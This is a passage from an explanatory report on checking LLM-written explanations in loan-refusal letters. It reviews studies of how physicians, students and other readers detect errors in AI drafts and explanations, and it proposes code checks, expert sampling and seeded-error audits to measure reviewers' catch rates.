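| 36 months instead of 48 | Code |
| A helpful factor described as harmful | Code, if the direction is in a slot; otherwise a language model has to read the sentence first |
| A required factor left out | Code, with the same condition |
| A stated reason that doesn't affect the decision | Code that changes the input and reruns the classifier |
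| An unsupported connection, such as passed courses "implying" research ability | An LLM judge with one narrow question, plus an expert who checks a sample |
| A true but minor factor given too much space | An expert |
| A misleading label or wrong fact in the source data | An expert |

Code is best for checking numbers, directions and omissions, and is most reliable when a template puts each item in its own slot. For instance, Indukuri and Agrawal's system counts the bullet points in a résumé with code, not a language model, and rejects a new version that loses more than one per job.

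Even simple rules can flag cases that only someone in the field can judge. Indukuri and Agrawal scored the finished résumés with a separate test, which flagged a change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst" that the system had let through. They considered the flag a likely false alarm, but a recruiter might object that "lead" suggests managing other people.

An expert's answer can often become a rule that code applies, as with the dietitians' sodium limit or the meaning of "critical" in a bank's records. The remaining errors are mostly ones that nobody has thought of yet, so a lender shouldn't send experts only the letters that an automatic check has flagged.

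Suppose 3% of 1,000 weekly letters still have a flag after two revisions, as in Claude's best result. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes an hour and a half. To learn what the checks miss, the officer also needs to read letters that passed. If the officer read about 300 of these at random and found no errors, the upper bound on their error rate would be 1%, by the same calculation as for the Siegen study. Reading them would take 15 hours, though the officer could spread this over several months if the system stayed the same. The calculation assumes that the officer notices every error.

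## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

An officer who reads 300 letters without finding an error has learned little about whether the letters are accurate if errors are hard to notice. The most direct evidence on how well experts notice such errors comes from medicine, where language models draft replies to patients' messages and a physician reviews each draft before sending it.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated this work with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before sending them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four.

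The medical reference service epocrates reports that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, or seven to nine physicians per draft if the range covers the four drafts. It also reports that 13 to 15 physicians didn't properly address the errors, so several must have edited a draft without fixing its errors. A physician can read a draft closely enough to soften its tone and still not compare it with the patient's record, so automation bias explains only some of the misses.

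In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Those ratings aren't unreasonable, given that 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, but a good overall impression doesn't help anyone find the other four.

The test was small, and four drafts can't represent every kind of error a model makes. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we don't know how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. But if physicians miss most errors in their own field, a lender shouldn't assume that its credit officers catch nearly all the errors in theirs.

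### How many errors would a reviewer stop?

The number of wrong letters that reach applicants depends on four things:

$$\text{wrong letters sent} = N \times e \times (1 - r \times c)$$

Here *N* is the number of letters, *e* is the share with an error, *r* is the share that someone reviews, and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The lender that sends 1,000 letters a week sends 200 a day. If 4% get a direction wrong, as estimated for Claude, eight letters a day are wrong.

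Three minutes per letter is a realistic reviewing time. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked software professionals to rate 20 explanations of how programs behave. The survey took 65 minutes on average, or just over three minutes per explanation, although each text had at most 150 characters. (That time includes four ratings for each text and some general questions.)

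If officers catch a third of the errors, as the physicians did, the results are:

| Arrangement | Officer time per day | Wrong letters caught | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 hours | 0 | 8 |
| Review half the letters | 5 hours | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Review all the letters | 10 hours | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| No review, but prevent half the errors beforehand | 0 hours | 0 | 4 |

Reviewing every letter takes almost four hours of work for each wrong one caught. Preventing half the errors, for instance by having code print more of the directions, would protect more applicants and take none of the officers' time.

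The one-third figure comes from physicians, so a lender's figure could be higher or lower. An officer checking a letter against the SHAP values next to it has an easier task than a physician checking a draft against a patient's whole history. But more than a fifth of the physicians' drafts were faulty, while an average of one in 25 of the officer's letters would be wrong, and it's hard to stay alert when nearly every letter is fine.

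A low catch rate also weakens the random check described in the last section. Reading 300 letters and finding no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1% only if the officer notices every error. If the officer notices a third of them, the bound is about 3%.

Reviewers are also under pressure to be quick, because saving time is often the reason for using a language model. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that 20 seconds of extra checking would cancel. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings and a nearly universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations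 between patients and physicians and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). A hospital or lender may therefore save time only if its reviewers check less.

### Readers who can't verify the answer

The applicant who receives a letter is in a weaker position than the officer because the applicant has neither the SHAP values nor the classifier. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people in a similar position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but usually not enough to solve the problems.

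Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separate explanation with reasons for the answer, or one with reasons for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
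|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In every group, people accepted around half of the wrong answers. The share was lowest among those shown reasons for and against an answer, and highest among those shown one-sided reasons.

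The results from Palod and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with no explanation, one-sided reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, so people distinguished between them better. The full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided explanation. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call "false trust", was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided reasons and 40.9% for two-sided ones.

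Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations is suggestive but could be due to chance.

Which kind of explanation is better also depends on how often the model is right, which was half the time in this test. If people accepted a better model's answers at the same rates, one-sided reasons would produce more correct judgments once the model was right more than about 64% of the time, because people would lose more by doubting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. This assumes all mistakes are equally bad, but for a loan applicant, believing a false reason for a refusal may be much worse than doubting a true one.

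Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the model's full reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 36% accepted and 67% correct when they didn't find it helpful.

### Invented content that nobody flagged

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 participants to mark any false or illogical statements in explanations of a simulated rescue team's actions. Participants watched the team search rooms, clear rubble and treat victims. They predicted a team member's next move, read and marked an explanation of its current move, and then predicted again.

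The odds that participants marked an explanation as faulty were 1.62 times as high when it contained invented content. This ratio was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no connection. Based on the reported standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. The study therefore doesn't establish whether people can detect invented content, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can't do so reliably.

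The participants' preferences provide better evidence. Some explanations came from a language model given the rules behind the move, taken from a simplified copy of the program. Others came from a language model that had seen only examples of the program's past behavior, and these contained more invented content. The odds of predicting the next move correctly were about 14 times as high with the first kind, yet participants showed no significant preference for it. In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation of the second kind didn't fit the team member's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of a different strategy.

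The explanations that used the rules still raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation, and participants did about as well with them as with explanations by a human expert. A plain template that listed the same rules worked much worse. Unlike the template, the language model's explanations could include the inference that a program that checks only for unexplored rooms is probably exploring. The same freedom that lets a model add false content can therefore make its explanations more useful, and readers may not be able to tell the useful additions from the false ones.

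### More confidence without more accuracy

An explanation can also make people more certain without making them right more often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw an AI model's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer. The students could change their answer at each stage.

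| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanations made people more confident without measurably improving their accuracy, though with only 27 people, the study could have missed a small gain.

Lukassen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a larger study of narratives built on SHAP values. They collected 2,730 judgments about a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they were associated with higher confidence. A control text without useful content also raised confidence, which suggests that the mere presence of text was enough. The narratives appeared to make people worse at one of the tasks, spotting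 forecasts made from unusual and unreliable data.

No people took part in these experiments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also stood in for the human readers. This is a serious limitation, because a narrative is supposed to help someone who can't read a table of SHAP values, and these models can. In the earlier test of predicting GPT-4's answers, LLM judges gained far more from explanations than people did, so we can't assume models and people respond alike.

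In the first of the five tasks, the judges had to estimate how far off each forecast was, using four categories from small to very large. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the program's general error figures, and 39.2% with a narrative added. Always choosing the second category would have been right 48.3% of the time, because 29 of the 60 forecasts belonged in it. The task was also a hard test for any narrative, because the narrative only repeated information that the judges already had, and that information was evidently not enough. The judges' confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when they received the SHAP values and error figures, then to 3.92 with the narrative, though this last increase could have been chance.

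People report understanding more when a chart comes with a text explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining seven AI systems, with and without a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt resembled a template, with six fixed parts, including how to read the chart, what it shows in this case and what it means in practice. With the text, ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points out of 5 and ratings of trust by 0.26.

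These ratings don't show whether participants understood more or should have trusted the systems. The prompt also included an instruction to mention any improvements in accuracy from earlier studies. In the published example, about finding defects in circuit boards, the text states that the heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that would probably raise people's trust in a system even if they couldn't read the heatmap. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, and the true difference could be zero. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time on the chart.

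### When explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues, who found no benefit in visual puzzles, found a large one in verbal reasoning. They gave 80 students with science and engineering backgrounds ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. All the students saw answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, six of them right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability that the model gave each option.

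| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. They did better both when the model was right and when it was wrong, which is what a good explanation should achieve. About two thirds of their 24-point gain came from following the model's right answers more often, and one third from correcting its wrong ones.

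Even this group corrected only 47.5% of the model's errors. To correct an error, a student had to reject the model's answer and also find the right one. Some students may have noticed that an answer was wrong and then picked another wrong option, so the share of errors they noticed could be higher.

An explanation supporting a wrong answer helps students reject that answer, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. Students can compare each step of the model's reasoning with the passage and find the one that doesn't follow, which they can't do when the model gives only an answer.

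All the students saw the same four wrong answers, so other errors might have been harder to spot. The study also had no group without AI, so we don't know how many of these questions students could have solved alone. The expert explanations came from an earlier study, and students rated them as less clear than the model's. Their lower score is weak evidence against experts in general, but it does show that a text isn't more useful just because an expert wrote it.

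### Explaining the reader's likely mistake

Another way to help is to explain why the reader's likely answer is wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025) by asking people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training, but pilates serves both goals.

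The system writes its explanation in four steps:

1. A model that has learned from an exercise expert's choices picks the best exercise.
2. A second model, which has learned from laypeople's choices, predicts what people are likely to pick instead.
3. Code compares the two exercises and lists where they differ in intensity, goals and setting.
4. GPT-4 writes up the differences within a template, adding common knowledge such as the fact that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

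In the explanation for Natalie, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for her flexibility. A one-sided explanation would list everything in favor of pilates without mentioning resistance training.

The researchers analyzed data from 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, 14 with one kind of support and then five more alone. The AI's advice was wrong on four of the 14. The table gives scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how people did on the first five:

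| Support on the 14 questions | Correct afterward, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from a one-sided explanation. The difference of eight percentage points is less than half a question out of five, but people saw only 14 short explanations. The comparison with no AI support is less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored close to chance only from the groups with AI. That would raise those groups' average scores, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

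People followed wrong advice as often with contrastive explanations as with one-sided ones. When the advice was wrong, people in the groups with AI support answered correctly only 14% of the time, about half the 29% that people without AI got on the same kind of question. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was an even worse choice. People who compared the two options carefully would still have chosen a wrong one.

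This design could suit refusal letters, because applicants often have a reason in mind too. For the German applicant, an invented version might read:

> The main reason was the length of the loan. Your credit history counted in your favor, though you may think it counted against you.

A credit officer who talks to refused applicants would know which mistaken reasons come up most, and the template could include a sentence to correct them. But if that sentence gave the wrong direction for a factor's effect, it would lead the applicant to give up a correct belief, so code should fill in the direction.

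### What can the reader check?

The most plausible reason these results differ is that readers could compare only some of the explanations with something they understood. Students could compare an explanation of an LSAT answer with the passage, but for a visual puzzle they had to translate a description back into shapes. Most of the exam problems required knowledge that the participants didn't have. Part of the difference may also come from the quality of the text, because the studies by Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the puzzles and the stronger ChatGPT-5 to explain the LSAT answers.

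In a small example from Akbarova and colleagues, one of the explanations stated that the year in a program's output changed from three digits to four. The two outputs, 0199-08-05 and 0200-08-05, appeared beside it, and both years have four digits. The software professionals gave this explanation a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 5, clearly below the others, and several described the mistake in their comments. Yet the median correctness rating was 3, the neutral point of the scale, so many people didn't firmly reject a false statement even with both outputs in view.

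A loan applicant can check some parts of a letter and not others:

| Statement in the letter | What the applicant can compare it with |
|---|---|
| "You asked for a 36-month loan." | Their own application |
| "Your credit history counted against you." | Nothing |
| "Approved applicants average 18 months." | Nothing |
| "We would approve a shorter loan." | The result of a new application |

Applicants can't check the direction of a factor, and a false direction often sounds right. They will therefore complain about wrong loan lengths much sooner than wrong directions, so a lender that receives few complaints shouldn't conclude that its letters are accurate.

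Code could print a short table of the main factors below the letter, showing whether each one helped or hurt. An applicant could then notice if the letter and the table disagree, much as the software professionals could compare the two dates. No study here has tested this, and the table would reveal only errors in the wording, not in the SHAP values.

### Making reviewers decide first

Reviewers might catch more errors if they had to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, though they disliked working this way.

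The exercise experiment did not repeat this success. People who chose an exercise first followed wrong advice 59% of the time, compared with 58% for those who received a one-sided explanation right away. The researchers suspect that the explanation was too persuasive, because it gave reasons why the person's choice was worse than the AI's. These participants also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a contrast before deciding. Deciding first may not help if people then read a persuasive argument against their choice.

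The students solving visual puzzles also answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students who were least sure of their own switched to the AI's in 82% of cases, and those who were most sure switched in 36%. But a confident reviewer will resist good advice as well as bad, so confidence is useful only if reviewers are more often right when they feel sure.

Another measure is to show people the case against the AI's answer. Besides the exam study, Buçinca and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which people accepted fewer of a language model's wrong verdicts after seeing evidence on both sides, and studies in which a second opinion reduced reliance on wrong advice in some situations. For refusal letters, a second language model could write the strongest objection to each draft for the officer to read. This would add to the officer's reading, and most of the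 objections would be unfounded, because a smaller share of the letters are wrong than of the AI answers in these experiments.

A lender could also send officers only the cases where the AI is unsure. Using answers already collected in a second study of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if they had used the AI's answer whenever it was clearly more probable than the next option, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves. This approach still needs to be tested in a new study. It probably would not have worked for the LSAT questions, where the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

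Before opening a refusal letter, the officer could look at the source data and write down the main reasons and their directions. This would force a comparison, but it would take longer than just reading the letter, and nobody has measured how many more errors officers would catch.

A lender can measure how often its officers notice wrong explanations by adding letters with known errors to their queue and making sure those letters never go out. If officers catch 10 of 30 such letters, the catch rate is about one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 51%. The lender could then try the new procedure on another 30 letters with known errors and see whether officers catch more.
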